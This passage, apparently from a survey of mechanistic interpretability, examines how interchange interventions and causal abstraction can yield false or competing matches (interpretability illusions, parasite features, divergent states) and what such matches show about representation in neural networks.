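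They also tested the 410M model at checkpoints throughout training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. A rotation came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Training evidently made the variable easier to find with simple maps, but the eight-layer map couldn't reveal this change because its scores were nearly perfect from the start.

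The results mostly held up in five other training runs of the same model. In one run, the search found no good alignment even though the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

### Memorised answers and learned tasks

Even the reversible map failed to fit one algorithm for the pair-matching task to the network. This algorithm stores the identity of the first object, and its IIA stayed at about 50%. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 interventions, it scored over 99% on those same interventions. With 1.28 million, it never got above 55%, even on its training data. The map probably had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not the large one.

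Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the maps in the theorem are very hard to learn. That is true for this algorithm, but for the other two algorithms, and for indirect objects, training usually found a map that scored well.

A stricter test evaluated the reversible map on names that weren't used to train it. The map then failed on the untrained 410M model, so its earlier perfect score had depended on the names used in training. On the trained model, the map still scored perfectly with new names, and a rotation scored fairly high. This is the paper's best evidence that a match with a trained network can differ from a match with a random one, even when both have an IIA of 100%.

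But new inputs don't always expose a false match. The objects in the pair-matching task are random vectors, so the test data contained objects that weren't in the map's training data, and the map still scored over 80% on untrained networks. Checking whether two vectors are equal is probably simple enough for the map to learn by itself. Testing on new inputs will expose a map that has memorised its answers, but not one that has learned the task. Repeating the search on an untrained network can reveal both problems.

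### Whether a contrived match counts as implementation

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept abstraction-under-translation as sufficient for implementation as well as necessary, even if the recoding is unrestricted. In their view, a causal explanation lets us work out what would happen if things were different, and so how to control them. An exact abstraction does this for every question we can pose in terms of the simpler model. For example, anyone who has the map for the two-bit network can make the network behave as if $B$ had changed.

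They add that a claim that a network implements an algorithm may be true and still explain very little. A good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in untested cases. We usually see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, the network may be trained further, and a task like "decide whether these two things are the same" has no fixed list of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the pair-matching task with shapes and faces. If we explain this by the three-gate circuit, we expect the child to manage with arrows too, if they can tell up from down. The map for the two-bit network doesn't support that prediction, because it is a list of 16 cases with no entry for a new kind of input. For predictions like these, they argue, the variables have to take a form that is native to the way the network works, so we need tighter limits on the map.

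This position is consistent, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim. By this standard, the two-bit network implements a comparison of its two inputs, even though its output never depends on the second one. Researchers who report finding an algorithm in a network nearly always mean more than that, so they have to defend their choice of maps as well as their score.

Some philosophers would restrict the maps to "natural" parts of a system, or use a separate theory of what its internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues reply that the goal of predicting and controlling the system as it stands can't justify such limits, because a contrived map already allows both for every question the algorithm covers.

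### The parallel with probes

Interpretability researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models that learn to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form, but a powerful one may learn to compute the property on its own, in which case its success is weak evidence about the network.

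Sutter and colleagues list several attempts to deal with this problem, none of which resolved it. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise and took that into account. Others reported accuracy at each level of probe complexity, or looked for the probe that gave the shortest total description of the data.

Interventions don't solve this problem, even though they test what a network does with its states rather than what we can read from them. A probe only reads a state, but an alignment map also determines which new state the network receives after the swap. A powerful map can therefore compute the variable from the source and construct a state that makes the network produce the required output.

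Experimenters can use the same remedies as for probes, reporting the IIA for maps of increasing complexity and running the same search on an untrained network. For the 410M Pythia model, these comparisons show that simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which a single score from the eight-layer map would have hidden. Sutter and colleagues know of no principle for deciding how complex a map can be before its success stops counting as evidence about the network.

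### Linear maps as a remedy

The most common solution is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. This restriction is plausible because units in the next layer typically begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction.

Sutter and colleagues tested the restriction on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm checks "first and second" and "second and third", then joins the results with "or". The other checks "second" and "first or third" separately, then joins the results with "and".

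In a network trained to use the first algorithm, a rotation gave that algorithm a perfect IIA and the second about 75%. In a network trained to use the second algorithm, a rotation gave the second a perfect IIA and the first about 65%. With a reversible map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

So rotations could identify the right algorithm here, but the more powerful maps could not. However, the network had been trained to store each variable in its own set of units, which guaranteed that a linear map could find it. A network trained without this guidance might store its variables differently, and a low score with a rotation would then be misleading.

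This does happen in small networks. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. Their states combine vectors whose direction shows which symbol occurred and whose size shows its position in the sequence. In a simplified version with one symbol, (3, 0) means "symbol R in position 3" and (0, 1) means "symbol U in position 1". Copying only the symbol from the second state into the first should give (0, 3). Swapping one rotated coordinate cannot produce this result, because every such coordinate mixes direction with size. If we describe each state by its angle and length instead, we can swap just the angle, but that recoding is not linear.

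It is less clear whether pretrained language models do anything similar. According to Geiger and colleagues, in a paper that cites work from 2026, nobody knows of a causal variable that such a model stores non-linearly. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) refers to growing evidence that neural networks encode relevant information non-linearly.

Part of this disagreement is about what "non-linear" means. Two common examples of non-linear representations are the circle on which language models place weekdays and the helix on which they place numbers. These shapes are curved, but each lies within a few linear dimensions, and swapping all of those dimensions copies the value. Feucht and colleagues swapped the months this way. Other evidence comes from non-linear probes that recover the structure of sentences better than linear ones. These probes show that the information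 is present, but not that the model uses it in that form.

A convincing case for non-linear maps would be a variable in a trained model that only a non-linear map can swap on new kinds of input. The same kind of map would also have to fail on an untrained model. No such case seems to be known, so linear maps are a reasonable first choice for language models. But linear maps can also contribute to the result themselves. In some of the Pythia experiments, a rotation achieved a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task.

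## False and competing matches when the maps are linear

A linear map can't store a long list of answers, so it can't produce a false match the way the last section's construction did. But it can produce one by combining two directions that the network never connects. A swap then picks up information along one direction and changes the output through the other, and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can still be high.

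### An inert direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ could change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value (here 0) on every input. So only $h_3$ seems to carry information from the input to the output.

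With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped $h_3$. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would have left the output at 1. Because the two inputs differ in $h_1$, swapping along the combined direction also changes $h_2$, which affects the output.

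Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* and looked for it in GPT-2 Small on the task where John gives Mary a drink. Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to favor the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the signal inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of 100% eliminates the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

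| What the swap copies | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

(The inert part in the MLP is whatever the MLP's output weights ignore. The residual stream has no such part, so they removed what three of the later heads ignore.)

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, copying one direction has a large effect, but copying everything, including that direction, slightly strengthens the preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one, so the match is very weak evidence about what this MLP learned.

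They expect the same problem in any MLP that sits between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. They also found it in GPT-2 XL, where a swap along one direction could change the model's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. In layers 20 to 35, a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights is almost equivalent to such an intervention. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

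### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the experiments and the word "illusion". (Geiger later became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

Wu and colleagues' most practical point is that the MLP swap changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Anyone using IIA would have concluded that the search had failed. Log-odds can also mislead, since moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already responded that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three parts with an effect of this size would together change the answer. In the factual experiment, Makelov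 and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably insist on training with many examples and testing on new ones.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the inert part is a bad test because it rejects even $h_3$ in the three-unit network. In their calculation, swapping $h_3$ gives an output of 5, but swapping only the part that the output weights use gives 1.8. The output drops because they don't rescale what remains of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length 1, which a swap along a direction requires. They write that rescaling would make the drop larger, but it brings the output back to 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network.

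There is a better argument for the same conclusion, which Makelov and colleagues themselves acknowledge. Describe the hidden state using three other directions at right angles:

| Direction | Does the state vary along it? | Does the output depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | yes |
| (1, −1, 2) | yes | no |
| (−1, 1, 1) | no | yes |

In these coordinates, the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0) carries the signal, and $h_3$ is the combination of an inert direction and a dormant one. We need a reason to prefer the original units before we can call $h_3$ real and (1, 1, 0) illusory. Makelov and colleagues think transformers provide such a reason, because a similar recoding of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and these parts of the model have different functions.

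So "illusion" may be the wrong word for the toy network, and 4.2% is a poor example of a successful match. The reply still doesn't explain why copying the whole MLP has the opposite effect, or why random weights work so well. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also compares learned directions with whole-state swaps, and concludes that the network does not itself produce the effect in the MLP.

### A gender neuron that seems to control verbs

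In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a more general problem, in which neither direction has to be inert or dormant. They start with a language model that has one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. Nothing later in the model uses this neuron, so deleting it would not change any output.

Suppose another direction in the same layer has a value $s$ that is $-1$ for singular subjects and $1$ for plural ones, and the model writes "are" if $s$ is positive and "is" otherwise. If $g$ is the gender neuron's value, "The man next to the counter" has the state $(g, s) = (-1, -1)$ and "The woman next to the counter" has $(1, -1)$. The model continues both with "is".

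Someone now proposes an absurd rule: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They look for the gender variable with the invertible linear map

$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = s - g.$$

We convert back with $g = z_1$ and $s = z_1 + z_2$. In the coordinates $(z_1, z_2)$, the man's sentence is (−1, 0) and the woman's is (1, −2). Copying $z_1$ from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), so $s = 1$ and the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives (−1, −2), so $s = -3$ and the model outputs "is". Every swap between a man's sentence and a woman's produces the verb that the rule predicts.

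In an undisturbed run, replacing "man" with "woman" raises $z_1$ by 2 and lowers $z_2$ by 2, so $s$ stays the same. The swap changes $z_1$ but holds $z_2$ fixed, so $s$ changes, and the map links gender to verbs even though the model does not.

Sutter and colleagues call such a match a *parasite feature*. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates two groups of inputs, with a steering direction, which changes the output, although the model processes the two independently. The illusion in GPT-2's MLP is a special case.

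### The conditions for a parasite

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three conditions:

1. Moving the state far enough along the steering direction always produces one output, and moving it far enough the other way always produces the other.
2. The two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of a gap along the discriminative direction.
3. This gap is wide compared with the spread within each group, ordinary states keep some distance from the points where the output changes, and the two directions aren't parallel.

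The third condition is needed because the map has a single amplification factor $k$. A swap moves the state along the steering direction by $k$ times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction. This movement must change the output when the inputs come from different groups, but not when they come from the same group. A wide gap between the groups and a small spread within them make such a $k$ possible. In the gender example, $k$ is 1, and any value above 0.5 would work.

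The theorem states that the match holds for every pair of inputs, but these conditions don't quite guarantee that. If the source and the base are the same sentence about a woman, the swap changes nothing and the model outputs "is", while the absurd gender rule gives "are". The proof tacitly assumes that the network's ordinary outputs already agree with the proposed algorithm, so checking those outputs is enough to reject the gender rule. False matches are more worrying when the algorithm also gives the right answers.

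A rotation is more limited, because a swap along one rotated coordinate must use the same direction to pick up the difference and to change the output. If the difference is at right angles to the steering direction, at most half of it reaches the steering direction. In the example, the gender values differ by 2, so $s$ can only rise from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to produce "are". If the neuron's values were −2 and 2, a rotation of 45 degrees would succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. The groups must be far apart relative to the range of values along the steering direction, and the spread within each group must be small along both directions.

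### The gender rule in real language models

Researchers can find the gender rule in a real model without adding a neuron. Sutter and colleagues searched for it in pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, using sentences with singular subjects. Their maps rotate the residual stream and then apply a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than rotations. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. A swap was supposed to change the verb if the two subjects differed in gender and change nothing otherwise.

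The search succeeded, with the strongest effect in layer 4. To see what it found, Sutter and colleagues moved test sentences to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed. Masculine and feminine sentences differed along one diagonal, while the verb preference changed along the other. They repeated the test for real subject-verb number agreement. There, the sentences already lay in the regions where the model prefers their verbs, so a single direction could both separate the sentences and change the verb preference.

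In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the rule's verb over the other verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. These shifts in odds need not change which verb the model prefers, and Wu and colleagues' complaint about log-odds applies here too.

Another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the sentiment. The researchers trained a map to make entertainment "positive" and food "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On sentences with new nouns and adjectives, the swaps multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37. Testing on new inputs therefore didn't expose this false match, although it did expose the one in the previous section.

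### The carry in two-digit addition

The gender rule is implausible, but a parasite can also support a plausible algorithm. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that language models add two-digit numbers as children do at school: they add the ones digits, carry a 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and include it when adding the tens digits. If a model has a carry variable, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

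Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of these problems, but searches using rotations had failed to find the carry in it. Sutter and colleagues trained their slightly more flexible maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 problems. They found a match with high accuracy in layer 20, which counts as locating the carry by the usual standard.

The plane had the same layout as for the gender rule. One diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without, and moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. The researchers then removed the plane from the model's state.

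| What they removed in layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane that the search found | 98.8% |
| A random plane (average of ten) | 99.12% |

Removing the supposed carry causes about three extra mistakes per thousand problems. Sutter and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but not proof, because language models can compensate for missing parts.

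When the search was repeated for a carry that changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, every one of these nonsensical variables reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Since maps of this kind can make the carry add 7, their success at making it add 10 is almost no evidence that the model adds this way. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps one stored non-linearly, but this search didn't find it.

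### States that the network never visits

An interchange intervention copies only values that the network produces by itself, but it can combine them in new ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues (2025), shows how hard this is to avoid. Suppose a network's states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Swapping coordinates can produce a state outside a set unless the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take.

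The researchers tested three common methods on language models from the Llama family. One adds the average difference between two classes to a state, another rebuilds the state from a small number of learned features, and the third is a variant of DAS. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

This divergence may be harmless, for example if later layers ignore it. In other cases, the new state activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which one unit of the next layer computes

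$$\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4).$$

Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 on all four. To turn a B state into an A state, an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit rises to 0.5. The network now answers A, but only because the edit activated a unit that no natural state activates. In a larger version of the network, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, even though the unedited network would not have answered C there.

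One suggested safeguard is to move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and check whether the network still gives the same answer. Here the check rejects the edit that uses the hidden pathway, but it also rejects the edit of the second B state, which reaches A through a unit that natural A states do activate. A rejection therefore doesn't by itself reveal a hidden pathway. Both edits fail because the check moves each edited state to the average of the two A states, which the network doesn't classify as A.

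Another option is to prevent divergence while training the alignment map. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a simulation with ten classes, replacing the usual DAS objective with this penalty reduced the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. Maps with less divergence also worked better on classes outside their training data. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty to the usual objective reduced divergence without lowering the IIA.

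The researchers warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for identifying the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

Parasites can also pass a test for divergence. In the gender example, copying $z_1$ from the woman's sentence into the man's gives $(g, s) = (1, 1)$. This is the model's state for "The women next to the counter", and it occurs often.

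### Several algorithms in one network

Even without hidden pathways or parasites, a perfect score may not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this non-identifiability and shows that several alignments can fit the same network.

A network that adds three numbers illustrates why. Its hidden layer holds $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in separate units, and its output is their sum. One algorithm for this task computes $x_1 + x_2$ and then adds $x_3$. Another computes $x_2 + x_3$ and then adds $x_1$.

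Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 7, 1). To test the first algorithm, we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), which changes the state to (5, 6, 3). The output is 14, which matches the algorithm's prediction of 4 + 7 from the source plus 3 from the base. To test the second algorithm, we swap along (0, 1, 1), which changes the state to (1, 3.5, 4.5). The output is 9, which also matches the prediction, 7 + 1 from the source plus 1 from the base.

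Both algorithms have an IIA of 100% on all possible inputs, and the maps are plain rotations. Yet the output unit adds all three numbers at once, and the hidden layer does no addition. With ten numbers instead of three, 1,012 different partial sums would pass the same test. A researcher who tested only one would report a perfect match and have no reason to suspect others.

### Checks beyond the accuracy score

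The best protection against parasites is to run the same search for a variable that nobody thinks the network computes, such as a carry that adds 7. If this variable scores as well as the real candidate, the maps are too flexible for the score to mean much. This control takes little extra work and requires no theory of which maps are acceptable. Searching an untrained network is a weaker control, because a parasite relies on directions that separate inputs and steer outputs, which a network may acquire only through training.

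For a match inside an MLP, experimenters should also copy all the activations at that place. The comparison is fair only if the two inputs differ only in the variable of interest. This was true of the sentences about John and Mary, but two addition problems can't differ in the carry alone. The two effects needn't be exactly the same size, since the direction in the residual stream also had a somewhat larger effect than the whole state. Opposite effects, as in GPT-2's MLP, are a much clearer warning of a false match.

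Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream instead of single MLPs, because a token's information can't bypass it. This makes their illusion less likely, but it doesn't prevent parasites, which Sutter and colleagues found in the residual stream. In the residual stream, it helps to plot the model's output across the subspace and see whether ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. To test whether the model depends on the subspace, researchers can remove it and compare the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size.

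Grant and colleagues advise reporting how far swapped states are from natural ones and looking for units that become active only after the swap. They also advise repeating the intervention in varied contexts, although no finite set of contexts can rule out every hidden effect.

Telling competing algorithms apart requires a different test. If a layer has already combined $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a sum, swapping $x_1$ by itself should no longer be possible. In the network with three numbers, swapping $x_1$ alone works perfectly, which shows that the addition happens later.

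## What a successful abstraction shows about internal representations

Causal abstraction only relates one set of variables to another, and its definition doesn't mention meaning. Researchers nevertheless often describe a match between a network and a simpler model in terms of meaning. After swapping the values in a subspace between runs, for example, they may write that the subspace represents the starting month, or that the network has a concept of sameness. Such claims about representation need further premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

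### From a match to a meaning

Suppose the three-gate circuit abstracts a network that solves the pair-matching task, and someone concludes that two hidden units represent the fact that the second pair matches. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The circuit predicts how the network responds to the tested interventions.
2. The match reflects how the network works and doesn't come from the map.
3. In the circuit, $B_2 = 1$ means "the second pair matches".
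4. The part of the network that corresponds to $B_2$ has the same meaning.
5. It keeps this meaning on inputs that nobody has tested.

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) directly supports only premise 1. Premise 2 can fail if the map is too flexible, or if it joins directions that the network never connects. The other premises concern *content*, which is what a state means. Philosophers distinguish content from the *representational vehicle*, the physical or computational item that carries it, as we might distinguish a word's meaning from the ink on the page.

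### Three tests on an equality variable

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations should carry *information* about the property, the system should *use* this information to perform its task, and the activations should be able to *misrepresent* the property. Harding takes these criteria from widely held philosophical theories and considers them building blocks for a theory of representation, not a definition.

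The hand-built thirteen-unit network is small enough to check all three. Its hidden units $h_3$ and $h_4$ correspond to $B_2$. When each input is 0 or 1, they hold (0, 0) if the last two inputs match, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ.

Harding measures information by how much the activations $h$ reduce our uncertainty about a property $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H$ stands for entropy. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the second pair matches half the time, so $H(Z)$ is one bit. The two units remove all of this uncertainty and therefore carry the full bit. In a large network, researchers can't compute this quantity directly, so they train a probe to predict $Z$ from the activations. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information.

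This is a weak requirement. The same two units also show which of the last two inputs is larger, since they hold (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other. But the later layers depend only on the sum $h_3 + h_4$, so exchanging (1, 0) for (0, 1) never changes the output, and the network carries this information without using it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares such cases to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

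To test whether a network uses its information about a property, Harding proposes removing that information, leaving the information about all other properties unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the information, so the edit has to make every plausible probe's prediction of the property less certain. Harding leaves open which probes are plausible, and the choice matters. In the thirteen-unit network, a probe could separate matching from differing pairs perfectly by checking whether $h_3 + h_4$ is above 0.5. When the sum is exactly 0.5, this probe assigns equal probability to both answers, but the later layers respond just as they do when the sum is 1.

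The requirement to leave other properties unchanged can also expose an unwanted feature in the supposed gender variable. If the variable also carries the subject's number, swapping it changes the number as well. A probe for number would reveal this too, but only if someone thought to train one.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing only the information about that word's part of speech should correct the classification. In the thirteen-unit network, we can instead create an error. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs match, so the correct output is 1. Setting $h_3$ to 1 makes the units wrongly indicate that the second pair differs, and the output becomes 0.

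When the map is sound, an interchange intervention tests all three criteria together. The copied state must contain information about the source input, and the output must depend on that state. If the variable has different values in the two inputs, the copied value is false of the base input, so the output should go wrong in a predictable way. Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, find that $B_2$ in the circuit meets all three criteria.

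Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to information and use, but argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation needn't mention errors. But information alone can't distinguish a correct representation from a wrong one. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as before, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side.

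### Where the content comes from

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. For example, $A_1$ and $A_2$ might represent shapes, $A_3$ and $A_4$ facial expressions, and $C$ a yes or no. Given these meanings, $B_2$'s place in the circuit makes it represent that the two faces have the same expression. Geiger and colleagues then suggest that a part of a network inherits the content of the variable it realises, so $h_3$ and $h_4$ together also represent that the expressions match.

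The argument relies heavily on this assumption. If $A_3$ and $A_4$ were the positions of two light switches, the circuit and the network would work as before, but $B_2$ would now mean that the switches are in the same position. We can conclude from the match that the network compares two things, but not what they are.

Even the meaning of the values 0 and 1 depends on the inputs. The last gate only checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal, and

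$$E(1 - B_1,\ 1 - B_2) = E(B_1, B_2).$$

The last gate would work equally well if 1 meant "different" and 0 meant "same" in both inner gates. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) emphasises the role of a representation's "consumers", the later parts of a system that use it, in giving it a definite content. In this circuit, the way the last gate uses the values doesn't determine which one means "same", so we also have to look at what causes each value.

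The words a language model takes as input mean something to the people who wrote them. It is much harder to tell whether they also mean something to the model. We can't settle this by appealing to inheritance, which only extends content from the inputs and outputs to the states in between.

The inherited content may also be more specific than the evidence supports. On the real-valued input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), the thirteen-unit network wrongly answers as if the second pair matched. If $h_3$ and $h_4$ represent exact equality, they misrepresent this input, and raising $h_3$ to 1 does correct the answer. But they may instead represent that the difference within the second pair is zero or less than 1/199 of the difference within the first. If we interpret the first pair's units in the corresponding way, the network never makes a mistake.

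The two interpretations agree on all sixteen inputs of 0 and 1, so a perfect IIA on those inputs can't distinguish between them. Exact equality is the more natural choice because it depends only on the second pair, but that reason doesn't come from the test. Baker and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in the brain. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and their activity could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a piece of texture.

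### Candidates for the vehicle

In the hand-built network, the vehicle of "the second pair matches" seems to be a pair of units. In a trained network, it is more often a direction or subspace spread across many units. Harding argues that a single activation vector carries no information by itself, because information depends on which other values could have occurred. The main vehicle is therefore the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. One pattern can also carry several contents, as $h_3$ and $h_4$ do.

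In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) asks what kind of thing should count as a vehicle in a neural network. According to Geiger and colleagues, Shea's answer is something like a set of points in the space of possible states. In the earlier example with two rotated units, the vehicle would be the set of all states with $z_2 = 1$, whatever the value of $z_1$.

We can know in which states a network carries a content and still not know how to change that content alone. For this we also need to know what to hold fixed. With a rotation, we hold fixed everything at right angles to the subspace. In the circuit $M^*$, by contrast, $B_1$ is 1 exactly when the unit $D_1$ is 1, but changing $B_1$ without changing $B_2$ also requires changing $D_2$.

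Geiger and colleagues conclude that we should think of the vehicle in $M^*$ as an operation on the circuit. On a given input, the circuit represents that the first pair matches if the operation "set $B_1$ to 1" would not change its behaviour. In their view, this satisfies all three of Harding's criteria. Their account stretches the usual idea of a vehicle, because an operation that nobody performs is not part of the network. Baker and colleagues, for example, treat a vehicle as an internal state.

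There may be no single answer for all networks. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that a network can contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. The sum in Llama's residual stream fits this view, since it has both a subspace and 28 neurons that mainly write into it. A claim about representation is clearer when the writer specifies which vehicle it is about.

### A map to an algorithm and a map to the world

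A causal abstraction maps a network's states to an algorithm's states. A claim that the network represents its surroundings also requires a link between the network's states and the world. Either can exist without the other. A network might match a modulo-4 counter even though its states correspond to nothing outside it. Conversely, a probe might recover the positions of pieces on a game board from activations that later layers don't use.

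According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), one family of theories explains content by a correspondence in structure between internal activity and some part of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take a related approach in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a World Model?* They start with a world whose state is $w$. An observation function $\alpha$ turns $w$ into the network's input, the first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into an internal state, and the rest, $f_2$, produces the output. The internal state contains a *world model* if

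$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every $w$. Here $\varphi$ gives a simplified description of the world, and $g$ reads the same description from the network.

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must be simple. Otherwise, we could choose any $g$ and define $\varphi$ as whatever $g$ returns. Researchers might restrict $g$ to linear functions or single neurons, and $\varphi$ to descriptions that a person can judge.

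Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call the world model a "homomorphic image" of the process that generates the data. But their definition covers only the world's current state, not how actions change it, so it doesn't require the world model to have its own transition rule or to satisfy closure.

They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input.
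- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies between inputs. If it determines the whole output, it is *causally complete*.

Finding a world's complete state inside a network may only show that the network kept its inputs, so it isn't enough to establish that the network learned the state. If a world with $n$ variables follows a fixed rule and the network sees only one number at each step, then by a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, $2n + 1$ successive observations usually contain a recoded copy of the complete state. For example, if the modulo-4 counter advances at every step, two successive low/high readings identify its state.

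Their main example is a "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in 2017. The network had learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons showed whether the review was positive or negative. Here the world consists of the reviewers and their feelings, $\varphi$ is a human judgement of the sentiment, and $g$ reads that neuron.

This world model is learned, since no single character of the input gives the sentiment. But whether it counts as learned depends on which functions are allowed for $g$. If $g$ could be any weighted sum, the fair comparison would be with weighted sums of the input, and counting words such as "great" and "awful" might predict sentiment quite well. The model is also emergent, because the task is to predict characters and no single character's probability gives the sentiment. It is causal too, since fixing the neuron at 1 made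 the network generate positive text and fixing it at 0 made the text negative. But it isn't causally complete, because the sentiment doesn't determine the next character.

Under the same conditions, $B_2$ in the thirteen-unit network counts as learned and emergent, but not as causal on its own. It is learned, even though Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand, because $h_3 + h_4$ separates matching pairs from differing ones and no weighted sum of $x_3$ and $x_4$ does. It is emergent because the output shows only whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. It isn't causal on its own because the output can be 0 or 1 for either value of $B_2$, depending on $B_1$. Only the two gates together meet the causal condition, and they are causally complete. Interchange interventions suit such cases better because they can show that a variable has a definite effect even if it doesn't determine the output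 by itself.

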